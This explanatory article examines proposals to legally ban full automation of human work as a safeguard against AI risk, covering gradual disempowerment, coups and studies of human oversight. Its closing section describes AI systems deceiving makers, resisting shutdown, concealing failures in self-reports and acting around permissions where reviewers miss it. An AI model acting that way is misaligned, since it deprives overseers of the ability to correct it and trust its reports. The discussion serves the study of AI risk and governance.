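# Legal bans on full automation of human work as a response to AI risk

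## What would a ban on full automation forbid?

A ban on full automation is a proposed law that would stop machines from taking over human work completely. Full automation means that machines do all the work in a given scope (a task, an occupation, a firm or the whole economy) and no person is needed. Supporters of a ban would still allow augmentation, where AI makes a worker more productive but the employer still needs the worker. They worry that people who are no longer needed may lose control of their economies, their governments or the AI systems themselves. If the loss were permanent, it would count as an existential risk, a term that covers both human extinction and a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future.

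No country appears to have banned full automation of human work across its whole economy, though some statute may have escaped notice. The laws legislatures have passed are much narrower. Khan (2026), in *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age?*, describes American bills on the subject as emerging sector by sector, mostly in healthcare, education, the public sector, journalism, critical infrastructure and criminal justice. Evidence about a general ban therefore has to come from partial precedents like these and from economic models.

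The definition depends on the word "need", which economists have made precise. Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, write output as F(ℓ, m), where ℓ is labour and m is machines. Machines can fully substitute for labour if, for any ℓ and m, some extra quantity of machines Δm makes F(0, m + Δm) at least as large as F(ℓ, m). This means that adding enough machines can always make up for the loss of all human labour. The elasticity of substitution is a related measure of how easily one input replaces another. When it is below 1, the scarce input limits total output, however much of the other input the economy has. Korinek and Juelfs distinguish technical substitutability from what they call economic redundancy, which occurs only when the machines that replace a person cost less than keeping that person alive, so machines could be able to do all work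 and still be too expensive to use.

A ban would legally require human labour even after production no longer needed it. It would not change the production function, and its effect would depend on where the law applies.

### One radiology department, four levels

In a hospital's radiology department, staff decide which patients to scan first, position them in the scanner, read the images, write the reports and discuss the findings with surgeons. Suppose software and robots come to do all of these tasks well.

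A task-level ban would make a particular task, such as signing a radiology department's diagnostic reports, a reserved task, which the law requires a person to do even if a machine could do it. The hospital could still automate the rest of the department's work and cut its radiologists from twelve to one, who would sign reports all day. The list of reserved tasks would also have to be fairly short, because a law against automating any task at all would ban dishwashers.

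If the law protected the occupation, the hospital could not replace radiologists altogether. Software could still read every chest X-ray unaided, provided the radiologists kept an essential part of their job. Clerks who type up the reports would be protected only if the law covered their occupation too. Legislators would have to define what a radiologist does, since otherwise a hospital could keep the job title while giving all the work to software.

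If the ban applied to whole firms, a hospital could automate radiology from end to end and still be legal, because it would need nurses, surgeons and managers. The ban would forbid, for example, an imaging company with no staff that receives scans over the internet and returns diagnoses. Even that company might comply by merging with a business that still needs people.

A ban on automating the whole economy forbids only the end state, in which machines do all the work everywhere. The hospital, the imaging company and even all of medicine could run without people as long as the economy still needed people somewhere else. No single employer could break such a law, because no single employer automates the whole economy. To have any effect, the law would have to impose duties on someone, and those duties would concern particular tasks, occupations, firms or machines.

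So the same phrase can describe a rule about one signature or a rule that doesn't apply to hospitals. The benefits that a society gives up by adopting the rule vary just as widely. Reserving the signature for a doctor takes a few minutes of the doctor's time per patient. Protecting the whole occupation could deprive the hospital of most of the savings from automation, and its patients of any gain in speed or accuracy that came from leaving people out.

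### Four ways to write the law

A human-in-the-loop rule is a legal duty to have a person review or approve an automated system's decisions. A law Washington State passed in 2026 requires a physician to review any algorithmic decision that would deny a healthcare benefit. Machines may still do all the work that leads up to the decision. These rules vary widely in strength. Virginia's 2025 law requires only "human involvement" in critical criminal justice decisions, while bills that unions favour often give workers the right to "reject, modify, and override" the output. California's SB 947, on hiring and firing, would require the reviewer to gather independent evidence. Khan warns that even a cursory review can serve as an escape clause. One reason to expect cursory reviews is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output even when they have reason to doubt it.

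A staffing mandate is a legal or contractual duty to keep a set number or kind of human workers on a job, for instance six radiologists on every day shift. The hospital may buy any software and let it read every scan, as long as the six are on duty. Compliance is easy to check because an inspector can count people, but the mandate doesn't ensure that the radiologists have any work to do.

Another option is to reserve particular tasks or whole occupations for people. A 2026 Illinois bill lists the parts of nursing that AI may not perform, including assessments, care plans, and decisions about triage and discharge. Rhode Island has enacted a law under which AI may support the delivery of mental health care but may not replace therapeutic functions. A 2025 Texas law prohibits using algorithms to deny healthcare benefits, though by Khan's description an algorithm may still approve them. Any task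 not listed in such a law can still be fully automated, so the law's effect depends mostly on what the list includes. Khan also reports campaigns to protect entire occupations, including teachers, court reporters and physicians.

The last design restricts AI systems by capability instead of regulating workplaces. Narrow AI is built for one domain, such as predicting protein structures; general AI can do most kinds of cognitive work about as well as people; superintelligence exceeds human ability in most fields, although legal definitions of it vary. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published an open letter calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed safely and controllably. More than 50,000 people had signed the letter by the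 time the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, covered it. Critics, including the policy writer Dean Ball, objected that the letter gave no details of how a moratorium would work. Under this type of limit, an employer may automate anything that the permitted systems can do. If a narrow system could run the whole radiology department, the hospital could use it and dismiss everyone. The limit would prevent full automation of the economy only if the permitted systems, taken together, could not do all the work.

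### The older motive: jobs and wages

Governments and trade groups were proposing bans on automation well before anyone proposed them as a defence against AI risk. Vivian Dong, then a student at Harvard Law School, collected several in a survey for the site OnLabor. India's top transport official had said that the government would ban self-driving cars to protect people's jobs, and a lobbying organisation for professional drivers in upstate New York wanted a 50-year ban for the same reason.

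This motive rests on a simple economic point made by Korinek and Juelfs: a person's wage for a job can't exceed the cost of having a machine do it, and that limit falls as machines get cheaper. But their remedy is nearly the opposite of a ban. They find that if machines produce enough, it is best to phase out work, starting with people whose productivity and job satisfaction are low, and to provide income through widely shared ownership of capital or an unconditional basic income. Someone concerned only about wages could accept this remedy instead of a ban.

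A basic income probably would not satisfy somebody who is concerned about control, because it replaces the wage but does not restore the dependence of employers and governments on the people who receive it. Supporters of a ban fear that losing this dependence would bring gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence step by step, without any AI revolt, as institutions stop depending on human participation. Korinek and Juelfs accept that work may produce political stability as a side effect, and that this could justify a policy of encouraging work. But they conjecture that in the long run society would find better ways to get the same benefit. Much of the disagreement between people who want a ban and people who would rather redistribute the gains is about whether it would.

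One law can serve both motives. Requiring a radiologist to sign each report protects the radiologist's job and also keeps a person at a point where a machine might make a mistake. Mixed motives are common. Dong mentions a San Francisco city supervisor who proposed banning delivery robots from the pavements mainly for safety, but also because they might take delivery jobs. Khan says current human-in-the-loop rules are meant to maintain public trust, protect against machine errors and preserve a "human element", and job protection is important to the unions that back them. Khan's list does not include preventing a permanent loss of control over AI, so a law that achieves its own purposes may still be poor evidence about that risk.

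A staffing mandate could create many of what Korinek and Juelfs call nostalgic jobs, in which employers hire people merely for being human although machines would do the work better and more cheaply. These jobs would serve the older purpose of protecting workers' incomes. It is doubtful that they would protect against AI risk, since a radiologist who is paid to watch software read scans all day may have very little influence over anything.

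### How near full automation is

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents the most direct measure of automation for computer work. Its benchmark consists of 240 complete projects that freelancers had already done for pay, in fields such as architecture, video animation and data analysis, whereas most AI benchmarks test isolated skills. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files and must produce the finished work. Human evaluators compare the result with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

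At the launch in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, had the top score of 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. Some of the rise comes from the set-up. The original agents had a budget of $30 per project, while Fable 5 had $150 and a second agent that criticised each draft. Even so, a sixfold increase in under a year is fast, and the July leaderboard does not include the stronger models that followed.

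For now, checking work is about as hard to automate as doing it. In the same evaluation, the Center for AI Safety built an automated judge to replace the human evaluators and tuned it on older models. Its estimate of GPT-5.5's automation rate was 17.9%, nearly three times the true figure. In one project, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator, but the 3D model the client had ordered was malformed, and catching this required opening the 3D file and inspecting it.

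A score of 100% on the Remote Labor Index would mean less than it seems to. The benchmark excludes physical labour, direct contact with clients and anything whose results take a long time to judge, according to *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the page of its co-developer, Scale Labs. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, add that the projects are too self-contained for high scores to show that AI could take over an entire profession.

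Results from an actual workplace support this. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models the regular tasks of their colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI. The best performers, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria required of a human employee, and a manager would have rejected or sent back every output. But the researchers had already excluded one task from the test, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right first time, and Epoch now partly automates it. A task can be automated in this way while the occupation remains. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two newer ones in its title, and none met the employee standard.

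Physical work is further from automation, in this case because of cost. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can perform three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, though mostly in limited settings. They are cost-competitive with people for only 0.3% of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling at their past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. This illustrates the gap between substitution and redundancy, and it means a ban that took effect today would block very little profitable automation of physical work.

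Meanwhile, more firms are using AI. In the US Census Bureau's survey for 21 September to 4 October 2026, 24.6% of American businesses used AI, up from 17.3% the previous November, according to the consultancy chart in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. In health care and social assistance, the share was 27.6%. Earlier figures are lower partly because, until November 2025, the Bureau asked only about AI used in producing goods or services (Federal Reserve, 2026). These figures don't measure full automation, since a firm counts as a user whether the software drafts a few emails or runs a department. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of firms used AI. Nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years. The executives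 expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over the next three.

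## Why would keeping people necessary protect them?

The main argument for a ban concerns a later stage of automation, when employers, governments and armies could all manage without people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a detailed version. It argues that economies and states serve people as well as they do for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking, boycotting companies and choosing what to buy. These institutions also can't run without human labour and thought, so whoever is in charge has to keep the population alive, reasonably educated and willing to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than voting does. It is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state that didn't need people.

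Gradual disempowerment would take away both kinds of influence, even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. Managers and officials hand over one job after another to machines that do the work better or more cheaply, and those who hold back lose ground to competitors who don't. If this goes far enough, people can no longer command resources or affect decisions, and they may be unable even to feed themselves. Kulveit and colleagues call that outcome an existential catastrophe because they expect it to be permanent. They argue from incentives and historical comparison, since no society has yet lived this way.

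### Workers and consumers

In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour, a share that has stayed stable for over a century. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. People earn money by making things and spend it on things they want, which gives businesses a reason to make what people want. In Kulveit and colleagues' example, farmers, logistics workers and baristas supply coffee for their own reasons, and the customer can direct their effort because she has money, which she probably earned by working.

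If machines do the work, most of the money paid for it stops going to workers. Unless governments redistribute on an unprecedented scale, households have less to spend, and people lose influence as consumers as well as producers. A union can't put much pressure on a firm that can replace every striker with a machine. If people refuse to work in an industry on moral grounds, it can use AI instead. Customers with little money can't hurt a company much by boycotting it.

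Firms have reasons to automate besides the price of labour. A human expert needs years of training, while a company can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing power. Employers owe human workers a minimum wage, safe conditions and social security contributions, but owe almost nothing comparable when they use AI. Once people believe that machines will take over a job, they stop training for it and employers stop teaching it, so capable people become scarcer and firms have more reason to automate. If a ban came late, it could therefore reserve jobs that few people still knew how to do.

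Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a more severe outcome. In relative disempowerment, people might be richer than today, through company shares or a basic income, but they would direct an ever smaller part of the economy. Most activity might go into vast computing infrastructure, for example, for purposes that mean nothing to them. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and suppliers of human necessities switch to machine customers because they are more profitable. Whether the milder outcome would be a catastrophe is debatable. Korinek and Juelfs's proposal to phase out work and share the returns on capital could lead to a very similar outcome, and many people might accept it if they trusted the arrangement to last.

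### Taxpayers

States depend on their citizens for taxes as well as labour. Kulveit and colleagues draw on Charles Tilly's argument that this reliance was a key reason states developed more inclusive institutions. A government funded by income tax gains when its citizens are healthy and skilled, so it has a selfish reason to build schools. If AI companies produced most of the output and paid most of the tax, it would have a selfish reason to look after those companies.

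In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) use the title phrase to mean the loss of powerful organisations' incentive to invest in people once general AI can do the work. In their account, governments and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money, through taxes or profits, and can threaten those in power, through votes or revolt. AI that replaces labour removes the financial reason and may weaken the political one. Drago and Laine dispute the common reply that some jobs are safe because customers will always want a human being. Parents may still prefer human teachers, for example, but a government that earns nothing from educated citizens has little reason to fund the schools.

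Drago and Laine draw their evidence from rentier states, which get most of their income from a resource such as oil instead of from taxing their citizens. The Democratic Republic of Congo has untapped minerals worth over $24 trillion, yet an estimated 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. But the pattern is not uniform. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two poor countries that each came under a long-lasting autocrat in the 1970s and had similar resource income per person. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and the president's circle kept the money.

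Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to how much each ruling elite feared for its survival, since rulers who face a credible threat of revolt buy off the population with welfare. Drago and Laine accept this but doubt that the threat of revolt would protect people under advanced AI. Rulers can withdraw welfare once the threat has passed, and AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones might remove the threat for good.

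Norway is the best-known exception. It has put its oil income into a fund worth over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 for each inhabitant. Drago and Laine attribute this to Norway having been a stable democracy with a capable and fairly honest civil service before it found oil. They also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Drago and Laine conclude that few countries can follow Norway. But the study also gives established democracies some reason for confidence, and it weakens the claim that a government will neglect its people as soon as it no longer needs them.

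Neither reading is conclusive, because even a rentier state needs people. Norway gets only about 30% of its state revenue from oil, and every oil state so far has had to recruit human soldiers, officials and engineers. Oil also runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries and the workers for them. A fully automated state would have neither constraint, so it falls outside the cases political scientists have studied.

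### Soldiers and officials who can refuse

Governments also need people to enforce their decisions. Kulveit and colleagues point out that if a ruler harms his soldiers' families and neighbours too badly, the army might overthrow him or stand aside while others do. Individual soldiers and police officers can also refuse an order. The possibility of mass revolt reinforces both of these checks, though a state with good enough surveillance might detect a revolt and stop it before it began.

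Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines what happens when AI can replace soldiers, officials and workers. Today anyone who plans a coup has to persuade soldiers to take part. Coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers there stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. A leader with robots that obey only him would not have to persuade anyone. He could also use obedient AI to replace officials who might resign or object, and members of the public who went on strike after the coup. Eventually he could do without his own supporters too, which no dictator has been able to do.

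A ban on full automation would not necessarily prevent this. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions, as long as the plotters could stop other forces from intervening. An army with people in nine out of ten posts is not fully automated, but the automated tenth might be enough to carry out a coup.

Some historical evidence supports the idea that rulers share power with the people who fight for them. Drago and Laine report an example from MacInnes and colleagues' work on competition between states. Bronze was scarce, so bronze weapons went to a small elite in chariots, which then dominated everyone else. Iron made it possible to arm much of the population. Massed infantry replaced the chariots, power became less centralised, and economic inequality fell. The example suggests that military technology can either concentrate power or spread it, though one episode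 from the ancient world can't show how a modern democracy would respond.

Forethought proposes safeguards much narrower than a general ban. One is to put junior officers in charge of small groups of autonomous weapons, so that a general could command a large force only through human subordinates. Another is to let only human soldiers respond to domestic insurrections. Both would create reserved tasks, as defined earlier. They would protect against coups only if the officers were willing to refuse orders. Officers who approved whatever the system recommended would add little protection, a weakness that experiments on human oversight have explored.

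Forethought also suggests training military AI to obey the law and refuse illegal orders. If such training worked reliably, an army without human soldiers could still refuse illegal orders, and this part of the case for a ban would largely disappear. But it is hard to specify what a machine should do in a constitutional crisis, when authorities disagree about what is legal. Leaders would also have reasons to demand systems that obey any order.

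### Why one institution may not rescue another

One objection is that institutions correct each other. If the economy stops providing for people, the state can tax the machines and share out the proceeds. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this moves the problem instead of solving it. Citizens who live on state payments lose their economic hold over the government, while the government gains one over them. Their welfare then depends on the state remaining responsive to them even though it needs them less than before.

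They make a similar argument about culture. Ideologies have often done great harm, but one that destroys its followers tends to die out with them. AI systems could keep such an ideology in circulation without human followers. People might ask the state to protect them by regulating AI-made culture, but this would give the government great power over what they read and hear.

Institutions can also influence each other in harmful ways. The tobacco industry used its profits for decades to shape policy and public attitudes, and companies that profit from automation could do the same. This gives supporters of a ban a reason to want it early, before the companies it would restrain are rich enough to block it. Still, governments have restrained powerful industries many times. Kulveit and colleagues say only that the links between institutions do not inherently favour human interests. They are pessimistic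 because they also expect businesses, governments and individuals to have growing incentives to replace people at about the same time. Someone who thinks voters would resist strongly and soon enough can accept most of this argument but reject its conclusion.

### A machine economy that nobody directs

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) gives an earlier and starker version of the argument. Krueger also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, so the two papers are not independent support for it. In the *ARCHES* scenario, well-meaning people set up autonomous corporations to make finance, supply chains or manufacturing more efficient or transparent. More follow in mining, oil drilling and forestry, and the corporations start to supply one another. Eventually a group of them can sustain and expand an economy with no people in it. Humanity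 then has nothing the corporations need to buy, so it has no trade leverage over them.

The danger in this scenario comes from side effects. People can live only within a fairly narrow range of conditions, and an economy that grew without regard for human needs would use up resources and produce waste on a scale that could kill them. No person or company would have decided to create such an economy, so nobody would be responsible for making it safe. Critch and Krueger allow that the leading corporations might coordinate to support people and protect the environment anyway, but their reasons would have to be unrelated to anything people produced. Kulveit and colleagues report that Critch later gave a personal estimate of a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control to general AI in a way that ends in extinction.

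Compared with the argument about taxpayers, this scenario would give a ban a clearer target. The law would have to keep people in control of at least one thing the machine economy could not do without, such as its electricity supply, but it would not have to preserve most jobs. However, Critch and Krueger also explain that this control might be hard to use, because switching off AI systems could be politically impossible if they ran something as important as food distribution. Their own recommendation is a general call for coordination mechanisms that keep people, and AI systems aligned with people, economically relevant.

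Critch and Krueger also warn of "human enfeeblement", in which people who leave most physical and mental work to machines become weaker in body and mind. An enfeebled society might mismanage dangerous technologies inherited from more capable generations. To catch the decline early, they suggest tracking attention span, numeracy, literacy, working memory, interpersonal skills and physical health. They offer no evidence that AI has already had this effect, and note that much of the research on how the internet and other media affect health was observational, which makes it hard to tell cause from effect.

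If the concern is right, it matters what a ban requires people to do. A staffing mandate could keep radiologists on duty while their ability to read scans faded from lack of practice. A law that reserved some scans for them to read would do more to preserve the skill.

### The remedies, and the missing plan

Kulveit and colleagues list several ways to limit the influence of AI. Governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, limit how far AI may act on its own in particular fields, and restrict its ownership of assets or participation in markets. They could also tax AI revenue progressively and use the money to support people and subsidise human participation in important sectors. Social norms could discourage AI that is too autonomous or not accountable enough. The list does not include a general ban on full automation, though the oversight rules and subsidies have a similar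 purpose.

They expect limits of this kind to serve mostly as "stopgaps". Each limit gives up some of the value that AI could produce, and the more it gives up, the stronger the incentive to get around it. A company might keep a person in charge on paper while the AI makes the decisions. Countries that adopted the limits could also fall behind those that did not, until the most powerful economies were the ones whose populations had the least influence. Both problems would be at least as serious for a ban.

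Other proposals would strengthen people instead of restricting AI, including faster and more representative democratic procedures, a requirement that AI output be understandable to the people it affects, and AI delegates that argue for a person's interests. Kulveit and colleagues also want researchers to measure the problem, for instance by tracking AI's share of GDP separately from those of labour and capital, or the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. But they admit that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment. A ban could still delay the problem, but nobody has said how to use the extra time.

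### Pensioners and the strength of institutions

Pensioners are a problem for the argument that keeping people necessary protects them. They do no paid work and employers do not need them, yet governments send them money every month and politicians compete for their votes. If laws and elections can protect people who have stopped working, perhaps they could protect everybody.

In *AI & Jobs*, Leicht asks whether people need leverage, meaning the power to defend arrangements that favour them. On the cynical view, which he calls the thin veneer, welfare and democracy exist only because workers could otherwise withhold their labour or revolt. The opposite extreme is the deep utopia, which he associates with Mechanize, a company that argues for automating all jobs. Optimists of this kind point out that societies have given more to welfare and charity as they have grown richer, and they expect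 AI to make the necessities of life very cheap. Leicht concedes that the trend in giving is real. It continued even as armed forces became smaller and more technological, which should have reduced ordinary people's leverage.

His own position, the thick veneer, lies between them. He expects institutions to work quite well for some time after full automation and then decay. Redistribution works today, he argues, because most people have jobs, face similar risks and can imagine themselves in one another's place. This suggests that pensioners may be a poor guide to how people without jobs would be treated after full automation. Workers expect to grow old, pensioners used to work, and a government that cut pensions would anger the workers on whom it still depends. After full automation, a small group of owners would support many people whose situation they had never shared and never expected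 to share.

Leicht's main example of what could follow is the American cut to foreign aid, where a very rich country withdrew small sums that reportedly did a great deal of good. The obvious weakness of the comparison is that foreigners who receive aid can't vote in American elections, whereas citizens on a basic income could vote against anyone who threatened it. Leicht answers that voting may lose its force once people are no longer necessary.

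Leicht doubts that giving people property or spending money would restore their leverage. Welfare payments do not make their recipients powerful as customers, because the government could keep the money and total consumption would stay about the same. If every citizen owned a share of the world's computing power, those with real power could take those shares away. Kulveit and colleagues cite a related argument by the writer Beren Millidge, who observes that the English landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite starting out wealthier. This example is a warning against relying on shared capital ownership, although losing political dominance is much less serious than losing the means to live.

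Being needed has not always protected people. Drago and Laine, following the historian Ian Morris, note that almost all farming societies were rigidly hierarchical. Those societies could not have survived without the people at the bottom, just as plantation owners depended on enslaved workers. Being needed helps people when they can safely withhold their work, and a law that kept them necessary would not by itself give them the right to strike, organise or vote.

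The pensioner objection therefore shows that institutions can protect people who don't work, at least in a society where most adults do. We don't know whether they would still protect people if nobody worked, because no such country exists. Leicht thinks this uncertainty should make even optimists cautious, because the decline he predicts would be slow and give little warning, and people would have lost the leverage to reverse it by the time it became obvious.

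### Protected jobs that produce very little

Leicht argues that people kept in work by law would still lose leverage if their jobs made up a shrinking share of the economy. Suppose people produce 60 of an economy's 100 units of output, and machines then raise the total to 1,000 while people still produce 60. A general strike would once have cut output by 60% but would now cut it by only 6%, even though nobody has lost a job. Leicht compares some jobs of this kind to a pleasant way of delivering welfare payments.

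The calculation assumes that the rest of the economy can carry on during the strike, but a ban could be written so that it couldn't. Reserving a task that all the other work depends on can give a few people a great deal of leverage. In the radiology department, one doctor who signs every report might account for a tiny part of the department's costs. If the law forbids the hospital to act on an unsigned report, she can stop its diagnostic work by refusing to sign.

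But this leverage comes from the law, which legislators can repeal. If the signers' strike became expensive enough, the government could let the hospital use unsigned reports. A worker whose skill no machine can match is in a stronger position, because changing the law wouldn't make her replaceable. Leicht similarly expects real leverage in jobs where people truly want a human being and the economy can't get around that preference. Jobs that survive because people are still relatively good at them fall somewhere in between, depending on how much it would cost to replace them with AI.

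Supporters of a ban want the law to keep people powerful, but the law will last only while people are powerful enough to defend it. Their best reply is probably that repeal is at least public. When firms automate one job at a time, workers can lose their leverage without any announcement, and there may be no moment at which to object. A government that wanted to abolish the tasks reserved for people would have to say so while the people who held them were still organised and could still stop work. A ban might therefore give people warning, even if it could not stop a determined government forever.

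Leicht would not rely on prohibition. He expects any attempt to halt AI research, or to steer it away from more efficient general systems, to meet domestic resistance and foreign competition. He would sometimes hinder plans to speed up full automation, but he would require human involvement only where it adds something. He also wants governments to support augmentation, so that workers with AI can compete with AI alone, and to build institutions that could cope if work disappeared. He says nobody is close to proposing global, durable institutions of this kind that would let most people contribute something of value.

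## Would a required human keep AI systems under control?

People could lose influence even if every AI system obeyed its owner, but AI systems might also act against their makers' wishes, for instance by deceiving them, taking computing power without permission or resisting shutdown. A ban on full automation might reduce this risk too. If every important process includes a person, that person may notice a bad action and stop it. AI that depends on people to run power stations, make chips and repair machines has a reason not to act against them. And if the law forbids firms to replace everyone, developers have less to gain from building AI that could. Psychologists and computer scientists have run many experiments on whether people notice machine errors, while the claims about dependence and markets rest on reasoning about incentives.

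### A staged fire

People may follow a machine they have just seen fail. *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (Georgia Tech Research Institute, 2016) describes an experiment in which researchers asked 42 volunteers, most of them college students, to follow a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room. A hidden researcher controlled the robot. With some volunteers it first went into the wrong room and circled twice. With several others it stopped moving, and an experimenter said it had broken down. Once the volunteers were in the conference room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the robot pointing to an exit at the back of the building, although they had come in through a doorway marked with exit signs.

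*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016) reports that all 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, even though half had watched it perform badly minutes earlier. Another 16 people took part in smaller trials of different failures. When the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, most people still did not leave the way they had come in. The lead researcher told R&D World that 37 of all 42 participants followed the robot, two waited beside it for instructions and three used the marked exit. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, writes that every participant headed for a blocked exit, but this merges the main experiment with the smaller trials.

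The volunteers were in a very different position from a paid reviewer at a desk. The smoke and the hurry probably made them more willing to trust the robot. The researchers suggest that it became an authority figure under time pressure, and in earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. Nobody had asked the volunteers to check the robot's directions, and they might reasonably have assumed that it had information about where the fire was.

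### People checking AI's work

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied work closer to the job a ban would create. They gave 36 people with at least basic programming skills six short tasks to complete with a coding agent, which writes and edits code on request. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it failed the automatic checks, and a comment explained the fault. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, meaning it broke a requirement but still passed the checks. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read the code, run their own tests and question the agent.

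Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. After 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence in the finished work at four or five out of five. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but people who often used AI agents did no better than those who rarely did. Success rates varied even more by task, from 8% on the hardest to 75% on the easiest.

A visible failure made people more careful, but apparently not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but if the pattern holds, reviewers of an AI system that has worked well for months will be poorly prepared for its first serious failure. That is a problem for any law meant to guard against rare failures.

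An inspector would also find it hard to tell whether a reviewer was really reviewing. In the experiment, how fast people typed and how far they moved the cursor did not distinguish those who caught a defect from those who missed it, and heart-rate and eye-tracking data gave no reliable sign either. Those who caught a defect did spend more of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. An employer or regulator would probably learn more by planting known errors, as the experimenters did, and counting how many the reviewers found.

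Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, found similar deference among people using AI for help. They set reasoning problems that tempt people into a quick wrong answer, and let some participants consult a chatbot secretly programmed to give either the right answer or a confident wrong one. People without the chatbot got about 46% of the answers right, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. People with it got 71% right when its answer was correct and roughly 31% when it was wrong. In an experiment with 359 people, those who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers 79.8% of the time, according to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*. Across all three experiments, with more than 1,300 participants in total, access to the chatbot made people more confident even when about half its answers were wrong,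 according to Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026).

Experts are less vulnerable, though it isn't clear by how much. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, giving the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Among the most experienced radiologists, the share of correct ratings fell from 82% when the suggestion was right to 46% when it was wrong. Among the least experienced, it fell from 80% to 20%.

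A wider survey of experiments is more encouraging. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited people from Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, who had little stake in the answers and a reason to hurry. The bias was much weaker, or absent, when experts did tasks from their own work. The mammogram study does not fit this pattern, although even radiologists may take less care in an experiment than in a clinic. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most controlled research on oversight uses artificial checking tasks, so these figures are a poor guide to any particular workplace.

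### How much control a fallible reviewer provides

A reviewer who misses most errors could still expose a system that repeatedly took harmful actions. If she catches each action independently with probability c, she catches at least one of n with probability 1 − (1 − c)ⁿ. At the 39% rate from the coding study, she would catch at least one of five harmful actions 92% of the time. At the 8% rate for the hardest task, that falls to 34%. The first catch would be useful if her employer investigated it and shut the system down.

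Assuming independence is optimistic, because a reviewer who trusts the system will tend to miss the second harmful action for the same reason as the first. Repeated chances to catch the system don't help if the first harmful action is irreversible. The coding agent also wasn't trying to hide anything from the participants, whereas a system acting against its makers would have reason to misbehave where reviewers were least likely to look.

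Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, explain why overseeing AI agents is harder than checking a single answer. An agent produces plans, commands and messages faster than anyone can read them, and sometimes reports on its own work in ways that conceal failures. Users who have to approve one step after another develop approval fatigue and stop paying attention. They also lose the skills they need to judge the work. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation, in which operators become less prepared to take over from a failing system as the system becomes more capable. Mitchell and colleagues add that developers may use people's responses to train later models, in which case careless approvals could make those models worse.

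A person who approves an AI system's actions sees only the actions that the system submits for approval. If an agent finds a way around its permissions, it may act without ever sending the required human a request. Access controls and monitoring software might stop such an agent, but a law about human workers does not provide them.

### Lobel's case against mandatory review

The law professor Orly Lobel argues that requiring human involvement can do harm. In *Automation Rights* (2024), she proposes a right to demand AI, and a duty to use it, wherever it outperforms people, and she would prohibit human intervention in some circumstances. She says lawmakers judge AI by its failures in isolation and should instead compare it with the people it would replace. She would compare them on accuracy, access, explainability, ease of tracing errors, prospects for improvement and legal liability.

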